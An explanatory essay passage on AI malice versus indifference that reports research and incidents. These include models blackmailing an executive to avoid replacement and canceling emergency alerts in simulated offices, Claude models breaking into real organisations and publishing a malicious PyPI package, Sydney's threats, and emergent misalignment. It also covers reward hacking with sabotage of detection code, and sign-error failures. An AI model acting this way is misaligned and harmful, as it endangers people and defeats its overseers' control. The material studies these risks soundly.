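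In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the prediction of catastrophe requires more than a proof that power is useful or that agents tend to seek some of it. An AI would have to pursue power so far that it disempowers humanity. Most companies want more money, for example, but few pursue it to the point of overthrowing a government. The rival-AI example has the same gap. It shows what an indifferent AI would do if its options had certain drawbacks, but it assumes those drawbacks.

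### Blackmail in a simulated office

Experiments on language models test a small part of the theory. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read and send email without anyone's approval. In the best-known scenario, the model read company emails showing that an executive was about to replace it with a new system whose goals conflicted with its own, and that the executive was having an affair.

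The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs.

When the researchers removed both the conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, the blackmail stopped. A machine that liked hurting people would still have had the executive's secret and a chance to use it, so this result fits instrumental hostility much better than malice. Instrumental hostility fits less well with another result, in which many models resorted to blackmail even when told that their replacement would pursue the same goals. An AI that cared only about its goal would have gained little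 by saving itself. The models may have placed some value on their own survival, or they may have been continuing a familiar story about a cornered machine.

The scenario was also highly artificial. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, and put the incriminating emails where the models would find them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. These models are now old, and the rates are weak evidence of how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use.

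### Attacks on real systems

More recent evidence comes from attacks that nobody intended. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine to find hidden text. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and withdrew part of its first explanation. It had originally thought that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thought that the models had been reckless and had been biased towards believing this.

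The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Much of this resembles the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, since the model sought money, accounts and access to other people's computers in pursuit of a trivial goal.

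The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed parts of the attack with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged this more often but was about as likely to continue the attack.

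Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide what they had done, or worked with other AIs. One experiment comes close to testing whether their hostility would end once it no longer served a purpose. An internal research model had started attacking outsiders after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the episode and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. A model that wanted to do damage would have had no reason to accept, but this one quit within four turns in every replay that started when the target disappeared. When Anthropic made the offer later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

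The models may still have given people some weight. An agent that cares somewhat about others can still be reckless, and these models did respond to some information about harm. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It attacked much less often after hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

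The attacks may not have been very calculating, either. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it, even though the reminder and the value of the flag were the same. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already been going. Omohundro's and Bostrom's theories concern agents that work out what serves their goals, but a machine that carries on out of momentum could do the same damage without that reasoning.

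## What models trained on human writing show

When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic found no sign of malice. Hostile language is much easier to find. Language models have threatened users and recommended enslaving humanity, and researchers can now produce such language fairly reliably, sometimes just by training a model on faulty code.

### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft let a small group of testers use a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* wrote that it had a kind of split personality. One persona, which he called Search Bing, resembled "a cheerful but erratic reference librarian". The other, Sydney, was very different and emerged in longer conversations.

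Sydney could be menacing. After Marvin von Hagen tweeted the chatbot's confidential rules, it called him a potential threat and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you," according to the technology newsletter Stratechery. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of such exchanges, includes one in which the chatbot wrote "I don't care if you are dead or alive" and another in which it called a user its enemy for pointing out a weakness in its security.

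Read literally, most of these statements don't express malice. Not caring whether a user is dead or alive is indifference. Putting the rules above a user's safety is closer to instrumental hostility, since any harm would serve to protect the rules. Calling a critic an enemy is the closest to ill will, but people also use "enemy" for someone who is just in their way.

The hostility was also hard to reproduce. Stratechery's writer repeatedly failed with prompts that had worked for other people, then succeeded by asking the chatbot about von Hagen. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, argued that Sydney was a fictional character. Microsoft's hidden instructions described a good chatbot, and the model wrote what such a character would say. Schmidt compared this to a thief in the film *Heist* who plans by imagining a cleverer man and asking what that man would do. Sydney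 was slightly out of its depth, so it bluffed, for instance claiming to have visited a website when it had only drawn on its memory.

In *varieties of doom*, Pressman cites the chatbot Sydney as evidence against the view, which he remembers as Yudkowsky's, that nobody will build an AI capable of spite. He deliberately doesn't elaborate, because he thinks spreading detailed accounts of torment by AI makes things worse. Yudkowsky's published prediction is narrower. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Prometheus Root's summary of Yudkowsky's book with Soares, quotes a passage predicting AIs "that will not hate us" but will have "weird, strange, alien preferences". Sydney is good evidence that a machine can sound spiteful long before anybody has solved alignment, but its threats don't settle what a much more capable AI would want, which is the subject of the prediction.

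### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues found much better evidence by accident after fine-tuning GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time. But it also gave bad answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, which carried the press release. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. They released the work in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026.

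The training data contained nothing obviously malicious. The journal's published *Peer Review File* records that the researchers removed all comments from the code and searched it for mentions of security. The words "kill" and "exploit" did not appear in the code.

A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone was therefore not enough, and the misalignment apparently depended on the assistant giving insecure code, without saying so, to someone who hadn't asked for it. One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees called this striking and suggested that training was in effect "inferring" the motives that would lead someone to write such replies, and strengthening them.

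In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to continue lists of numbers, a task with no code and hardly any language. The model too became misaligned when the numbers had sinister associations, but not when they were ordinary. The researchers also tried a base model, which has had pretraining but no training as an assistant. When asked to fill in a web page for a visitor who felt bored, it sometimes produced a page that told the visitor to hurt themselves.

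### The referees disagree

The referee who had been impressed by the control also objected that the paper lumped together two kinds of misalignment. Research on dangerous AI had concentrated on machines that would harm people for instrumental reasons, such as their own survival. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers fitted that description, but others expressed hatred of people as a terminal value, for example by "declaring pleasure in human suffering". The referee thought this second kind particularly important to understand, and perhaps new to the experimental literature.

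Betley and colleagues agreed that there was plenty of evidence of misbehaviour for its own sake, since many of the answers were extreme and served no apparent purpose. But they were not confident enough to draw a strong conclusion, and they doubted that anyone could talk meaningfully about these models' goals. In one experiment, whether the prompt said "you get points" or "you lose points" made no important difference. That counts against an instrumental motive, because a model that misbehaved to earn points should respond to them. It counts less against malice, which needs no reward, but a model with no aim would also ignore the points.

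A second referee was much more sceptical. Models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most about 3% of the questions the researchers had chosen in advance. The referee thought this too little to support talk of "misaligned personas", especially because the tests used a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The referee also questioned whether the control showed that the model had "perceived" deception in the other requests, since requests that mention a computer security class may simply contain strong cues for harmless answers.

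The low rates soon became a weaker objection. Betley and colleagues repeated the test at lower temperatures and still found the effect, with no clear pattern across temperatures. They also cited Chua and colleagues, who found that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on insecure code and 51% after training on subtly harmful security advice. Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers about 40% of the time from smaller models, and nearly all of the models' answers were coherent.

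Even at these rates, roughly half of the answers were acceptable. The same model could recommend something cruel once and something sensible the next time it was asked the same question. Betley and colleagues suggested, as an intuition rather than a theory, that each request may activate several personas, some misaligned and some not, and that chance determines which one produces the answer.

The sceptical referee's main complaint was that the finding was unsurprising. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that one direction in a network's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so one might expect training on bad code to weaken refusal everywhere if it weakened it in one area. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns how a model responds to harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for them. They had also tested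 "jailbroken" models, which had lost their refusals, and found that these behaved quite differently from their own model. The first referee recommended publication and remarked that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode might be a case of emergent misalignment outside the laboratory. The second still had substantial reservations.

### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. They first showed that the effect did not depend on training on code. They wrote sets of bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and training GPT-4o on any one of them made it broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting. Subtly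 wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the network's internal activity into 2.1 million "features", each active on only a small share of text. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and artificially increased each one in the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering. The ten that most strongly controlled misalignment included one they named the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

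Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and sarcasm in fan fiction. Others concern conflict in fiction, understatement and scathing reviews. Some of the "malicious" answers may therefore be closer to jokes than threats. The models trained on obviously bad advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active.

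OpenAI also trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding them for bad replies. The models became broadly misaligned even though this training gave them only a score and no examples to copy. Some referred in their written reasoning to characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona and "AntiGPT". Wang and colleagues concluded that a network learns many personas in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones that make such advice more likely, along with their other habits.

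A network trained to write insecure code can learn to be a villain, even though learning only to write insecure code would have been enough. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broad solution is easier than the narrow one because it fits the training data better, is more stable, and draws on something that already had more influence in the pretraining text.

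Researchers at Anthropic found similar patterns using a method they called persona vectors. They instructed a model to be evil and then to be kind, and took the difference between its internal activity in the two cases. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data pushed models along the resulting "evil" direction. *SYNC* (2026), which reuses this trait, defines it partly as treating harm to people as "something to pursue or supply". Only pursuing harm is malice in the sense used here, because a model that supplies a dangerous recipe on request may just be obedient. *SYNC* also combines the evil trait with flattery and invented facts, and describes the result as "indifferent to the user's actual interests". OpenAI's measure of misalignment likewise counted both malicious intent and the promotion of illegal acts. So we can't tell from a high score for "evil" or "misalignment" whether a model is expressing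 malice or indifference.

### Cheating in training

Developers are unlikely to train a model on thousands of insecure programs by mistake. They are more likely to accidentally reward one for cheating, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might instead make the tests report success.

Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on their main measure of misalignment, but it deceived people more, sabotaged oversight more, and had a more active toxic-persona feature. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a broader effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training process where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat,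 it became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated as before, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread. As in the control with the security class, the same conduct had different effects depending on whether it broke an understanding with the person who gave the task.

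### Do stories about evil AI make it worse?

If models learn villainous behavior from human writing, Ellison's story and decades of articles about robot uprisings may be part of the problem. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They first fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then looked for the features responsible. In Google's Gemma 3, increasing one feature that is normally active when users try to unlock an "evil" mode made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher rate than fine-tuning on the bad advice had produced. Increasing randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

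Next, they searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. The documents came from an open collection, used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text. Stories about villains, domination, and people or machines with harmful power recurred in the results. This supports the idea that the characters come from human writing.

But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned. It worked only when the researchers had another model rewrite the same content as questions and answers. Apparently a model can read about a villain without adopting the part, whereas examples of an assistant behaving like one are much more effective. (The machine-written phrasing may also matter, since every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment had come from a language model.)

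Pretraining may be different, because it forms a model's idea of what an AI is. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened both effects but did not remove them.

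These results don't really conflict. Vetter and colleagues added human stories to finished assistants, while Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents to models that were still being trained. Together, the results suggest that stories about evil AI matter, but that more stories about good AI could offset their effect. Neither experiment measured the effect of a single famous story, which is probably very small given how many documents a modern training set contains.

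### An argument against personas

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that these models gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to their training data. They collected 822 user questions that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any bad training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each question lay from the average for the training examples. After training, another model scored the answers for evil. Over twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil fell steadily with distance and 0 that the two were unrelated. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the models acquire an evil persona, which should make them about equally evil on every subject.

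They then used a broader set of questions to compare models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models simply instructed to be evil.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

The average for the instructed models is close to zero, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that playing an evil persona is a different phenomenon. But the individual figures vary too much to support a strong conclusion. In Olmo the two columns are nearly identical, and in Gemma the instructed model was more evil on questions far from the training data. A persona may also appear in some conversations and not in others, as Sydney did.

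Their other results are stronger. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the misalignment on average. They also tested whether all misaligned models share one internal "evil" direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%, which a single shared direction could not explain.

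Research on personas also suggests that models can take on several unpleasant characters, and that the training data influences which of them appear. OpenAI's code-trained models talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. In Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found one feature that produced a megalomaniac ("all worshipping me"), another that produced lectures on how men and women should behave, and a third that produced rabble-rousing.

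*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cites an experiment in which Woodruff caused emergent misalignment by training a model on unpopular tastes. Li and colleagues reproduce a harmless example from this kind of data, in which the assistant confesses to "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". If such data can make a model misaligned, training can do so without conveying a wish to hurt anyone. It may be enough to convey an assistant that enjoys being contrary.

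### A role, a preference or lost restraint

The referee who pointed to refusals offered the simplest explanation, that developers train a model to behave and further training damages that restraint. This can't be the full explanation, because a model that had never learned restraint would then already be hostile. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, and it scored 7% for misalignment because of bad behaviour in a few areas, but it wasn't hostile in general until the researchers trained it on bad advice. Restraint still matters. Vetter and colleagues found that bad training weakened features linked to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant, and that strengthening some of these made misaligned models behave better. In OpenAI's experiments with rewards, models without safety training also became more misaligned than those that had it.

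There is only weak evidence for the opposite reading, that the declarations of hatred show a real preference for people to be worse off. Most of the experiments only asked a model questions and had another model grade the answers. Zhou and Ackerman also found that the outcomes that models ranked highly had hardly any effect on how well the models worked.

The apparent hatred was also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on the same number of examples of correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original training, reduced the score to 0.5%. A deep-seated wish to see people suffer should not disappear after so little training on health advice. But the retraining may not have fully removed the misalignment.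 Dubiński and colleagues (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then returns when a prompt contains the right trigger.

The explanation that fits the evidence best is that the models play several learned roles rather than a single evil one. This explains the comic-book tone, the named characters in the models' reasoning, the mixture of good and bad answers, and why it mattered whether the user had asked for bad code. It also explains why some answers express malice as a terminal value. Villains in fiction often enjoy cruelty for its own sake, so a model that imitates them will produce answers expressing the same enjoyment.

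Calling the malice a role is not very reassuring, because a model connected to real computers can do real damage while playing one, as the model that sabotaged Anthropic's code did. The victims of a cruel persona are harmed just as much even if the same network could have played someone kinder. On present evidence, though, these roles tend not to persist. Unlike AM, which torments its victims for 109 years in Ellison's story, these models often failed to stay hostile from one answer to the next.

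### Unstable personalities

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers personas a serious source of danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticises the standard argument about power-seeking for assuming that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal. He thinks models are psychologically more complicated, because they acquire humanlike motives and personas from their training text. He worries that an AI might base its expectations about itself on science fiction about machines that rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. Or it might develop a personality that we would call paranoid, violent or unstable in a person. In a very powerful system, any of these could lead to mass killing.

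Few of Amodei's examples fit the traditional picture of either malice or indifference. A paranoid AI that kills people because it imagines they are plotting against it might not want them to suffer, but it wouldn't be indifferent to them like an AI that uses their atoms to make paperclips. An AI that punished humanity for eating meat would be closer to AM, since it would act out of ill will towards a whole species. Amodei presents these as possibilities, and he thinks developers can do a good deal to prevent them. His example is the reward-hacking experiment. He thinks Claude came to see itself as a "bad person" after cheating, and that changing its instructions solved the problem.

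People who expect indifference can reply that none of this shows what a more capable system would pursue. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a network may likewise write Sydney's lines without sharing Sydney's hostility. The hostility would then be evidence of the network's skill at writing characters, and any goals the network has would come from somewhere else. As developers rely more on rewarding models for completing long tasks, that training could come to matter more than any character the models learned from books.

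*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, argues that developers mostly choose among characters the network has already learned, and that the assistant's character explains much of a model's behavior. But it leaves open whether the network has goals of its own behind the character. If it does, a friendly persona is as unreliable a guide to those goals as a hostile one. Someone who dismisses Sydney's threats because a language model was only writing a character cannot treat a current assistant's good manners as proof that it cares about people.

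## Sign errors and other near misses

An AI that really cared about people, rather than just playing a friendly character, would know what they find unbearable. It would differ from a malicious AI only in the sign of c, its weight on human welfare. If a fault reversed that sign, an attempt to build a caring AI could produce something like AM, the tormentor in Ellison's story.

A sign error is a fault that makes a system minimize what its developers meant it to maximize. In the earlier example, people's welfare was 100 if the AI left them alone, 0 if it killed them and −1,000 if it tormented them. An AI that maximizes welfare leaves them alone. If a minus sign is added in front of welfare, the scores become −100, 0 and 1,000, so the AI torments them. It still understands the world and plans as well as before.

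The reversed AI is malicious by the definition used here, even though nobody designed it to hate and it has no grudge. The argument that an AI would have no reason to hate therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses "hyperexistential" to describe the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that an AI's design should be so far from any design that would cause such an outcome that no small change could turn one into the other. An AI that maximizes an exact copy of V, the function representing human values, breaks this rule because flipping a single sign would make it maximize −V.

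Yudkowsky used Ellison's story as his example and thought few goals would lead to its outcome. Most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people. An AI would create a world like AM's only if its goals singled out outcomes that people would find worse than death, and a paperclip maximizer's goal doesn't do that.

Developers who aim at human values can make an AI more likely to end up with the goal of lowering human welfare, because that goal is close to the one they intend. In the toy example, exactly one of two million possible goals was to lower human welfare, so an AI with a random goal would have a one in two million chance of getting it. Now suppose that developers give an AI the goal of raising human welfare, with a one in 10,000 chance that some fault reverses it. This AI is 200 times more likely to have the goal of lowering human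 welfare than the AI with a random goal.

Yudkowsky didn't think developers could keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. They would have to rely on preventing errors, as engineers do with calculators. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34, and nobody worries about it. But fates worse than death are so bad, and such a small share of possible designs lead to them, that he thought it worth staying well away from them even if the probability was already tiny.

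One tempting precaution is a decoy. The developers set U = V + W, where W (not human welfare here) gives a hugely negative value to something trivial. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number on it that nobody would otherwise write down. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

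He argued that this would fail because the AI would have a reason to remove the decoy. While it is working properly, the AI tries to prevent such pieces of paper from existing. It can work out that anyone who made them would probably do so only because its utility function singles them out. The best way to prevent them is therefore to leave W out of its successor's utility function, which leaves V without a decoy. A better decoy might be an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, since deleting W would not stop it. The developers would then have to choose a weight that made the AI spend only a little effort on preventing the event. Even this decoy does nothing if the fault reverses V alone, because the AI then maximizes −V + W.

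Yudkowsky preferred not to give an early AI a full account of human values. He would instead give it a limited task and have it avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. It would avoid both torturing people and repainting their houses because its operators had approved neither. With its goal reversed, it might still do terrible damage, but its goal would not single out any state worse than death. People who label examples for it could help by giving death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". The drawback is that developers would have to put off teaching an AI everything people value, which is the aim of many approaches to alignment.

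The idea reappears in Yudkowsky's fiction, where an imaginary civilization plans a limited AI for emergencies. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the civilization's list of safety rules. According to the list, an AI that maximizes people's true values is close to one that minimizes them because "it knows how to do that and lacks only the putative desire". Another rule is that the AI should look only for an adequate solution to a problem, never the best one. This might also make a sign error less harmful, since an AI built this way would presumably stop well short of the worst it could do if its goal were reversed.

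### Almost right

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, has explored what he calls near misses, in which an attempt to give an AI good goals nearly succeeds and the result is worse than if the attempt had failed completely. This is almost the reverse of the term's meaning in reports on industrial accidents, where a near miss is an incident in which nobody got hurt.

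Tomasik's simplest case, SignFlip, is a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic. An AI contains a perfect representation of human values, but a cosmic ray flips its sign. The AI then spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment. Error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays. Tomasik worries slightly more about human mistakes, like the minus-sign errors he made in otherwise correct answers to college physics problems. Separate teams could guard against these by specifying the values independently and comparing the results.

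He also gives an example from politics. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email, supposedly from Google, warning him about hackers. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. One of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "legitimate" and that Podesta should get a new password at once, and the hackers got into the account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The reply did harm because it was almost correct, whereas either a correct reply or gibberish would have kept the hackers out.

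In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and the brains it builds suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind or planet would contain far less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. In terms of the formula, the AI might have a positive c but the wrong W. Tomasik still considers a universe full of such minds terrifying.

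Values that are safer in one case can be more dangerous in the other. An AI that valued only happiness, and gave suffering no weight, would be fairly safe in SignFlip, since the worst outcome by its standards is a universe without happiness. But it would be dangerous in MisconfiguredMinds, because it would want to create as many minds as it could. An AI concerned only with preventing suffering would have no reason to create those minds, but it would be disastrous in SignFlip.

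Tomasik illustrates that last danger with a calculation. Count the most suffering an AI could create as 1, and suppose that the future will contain a millionth of that by default. Let p be the probability that a sign error reverses an AI built to minimize suffering. If all goes well, the AI reduces suffering to zero, and if the sign flips, it creates the maximum. Expected suffering is therefore p with the AI and one millionth without it, so building the AI increases expected suffering if p is greater than one in a million. Someone who wanted to maximize paperclips would hardly need to worry about a reversal, because a paperclip minimizer could remove only the few paperclips that the future would contain anyway.

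Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. Its conclusion depends entirely on the figure of a millionth, which he made up. If the default were a thousandth of the maximum, the AI would be worth building at any p below one in a thousand. He has no settled view on whether the risk of reversal makes concern for suffering harmful overall. He suspects that such concern does a lot of good among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

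He compares the effect of alignment research on near misses to the Laffer curve from economics, in which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. With no alignment research, an AI ends up with a goal like making paperclips, and the risk of a near miss is about zero. With perfect research, the AI shares human values and the risk is zero again. The risk peaks somewhere in between. More research makes a near miss more likely before the peak and less likely after it, and nobody knows which side of it humanity is on.

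The curve isn't an argument for abandoning alignment, because it leaves out every other source of suffering, including any a paperclip maximizer might cause, and all the good an aligned AI could do. Tomasik thinks anyone worried about near misses would achieve more by studying how to avoid them, for example through Yudkowsky's principle, than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research in general.

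### OpenAI's accident with GPT-2

A sign error affected a real language model in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers read four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people will like a text. They then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations that earned a high reward, which they defined as

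R = r − βK

Here r is the reward model's score, K measures how far the text has drifted from what the original GPT-2 would write, and β sets how much the drift counts. The penalty is necessary because a model trained to maximize r alone stops writing English. The researchers trained one such model, and it produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. OpenAI never released the exact details. In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, Writer suggests that the program applied the mistaken sign to both the penalty and the total. The two reversals of the penalty would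 then cancel out, leaving only the reward reversed.

| What the bug reverses | Resulting reward | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − βK | readable text that people like |
| The total only | −r + βK | gibberish |
| The total and the penalty | −r − βK | readable text that people dislike |

The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its sentiment was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They found it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop the production line.

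The output was maximally bad only by the standards of those instructions, since people can write much worse things than pornography. But the instruction meant to keep out explicit text steered the reversed model towards it. Yudkowsky had warned two years earlier that identifying a bad outcome to a system makes it easier for a fault to cause it.

### From GPT-2 to a powerful AI

The accident is good evidence that competent engineers can miss a sign error and that such an error can leave a system's abilities intact, but it is much weaker evidence that a powerful AI might end up maximizing −V.

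Most reversals would probably just break the system. GPT-2 stayed coherent only because the bug happened to reverse the penalty too. Other sign errors would be harmless for similar reasons. If a bug reversed the bonus that some training methods give for trying new things, the system would stop exploring and learn very little. To produce SignFlip, a fault would have to reverse an AI's values without damaging its knowledge or planning ability. This is less far-fetched for language models than for systems that learn everything from reward, because a language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, before developers start rewarding it. GPT-2, for example, could already write when the faulty training began.

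Developers would probably also catch the error. Bugs tend to survive testing when their effects are subtle, but anyone who read a page of the reversed GPT-2's output would have known something was wrong. A weak system could not hide the problem, but a reversal would be harder to catch if it happened after testing, or in an AI already capable of faking good behaviour. Even so, keeping the chance of a reversed AI down to Tomasik's threshold of one in a million would require very high reliability. If one project in a thousand contained a sign error, tests could miss no more than one in a thousand of those errors.

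The biggest difference is that nobody gives a modern language model an explicit V. Developers still use reward models, but these only roughly approximate what people prefer and are often wrong about individual answers. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat many of these mistakes as small sign errors. In the method they study, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2. The average is 4, so training should discourage the third. If the reward model mistakenly gives the third answer a 5, the average rises only to 4.5, so training encourages that answer instead.

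Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change in the reward model that would flip each answer's sign, and give less influence to the answers that would flip most easily. In tests on summarising and following instructions, this produced better answers than rival methods in most cases. The gain supports their assumption that flipped signs are a common cause of reward hacking. But these errors are scattered over individual answers, and don't reverse everything a model has learned about what people want. They usually make its answers worse in ways the reward model's scores don't reflect, but far from as bad as possible.

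But even a rough V might be enough to cause a disaster. The GPT-2 reward model captured very little of human values, and reversing it still gave a coherent result. An AI that minimized a crude measure of human happiness would not reach the worst possible outcome, but the outcome might seem just as bad to the people living under it.

Yudkowsky's remedy is also harder to apply to language models. He wanted the AI not to contain the information that identifies fates worse than death, but language models learn a lot of it from pretraining on human writing, including Ellison's story. Even if developers leave this information out of the reward, they can't easily stop the network from learning it.

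### A learned reversal?

Emergent misalignment looks a little like a learned sign error. After narrow training on bad examples, a model that used to give good answers starts giving bad ones on unrelated subjects, even though no programmer has reversed anything.

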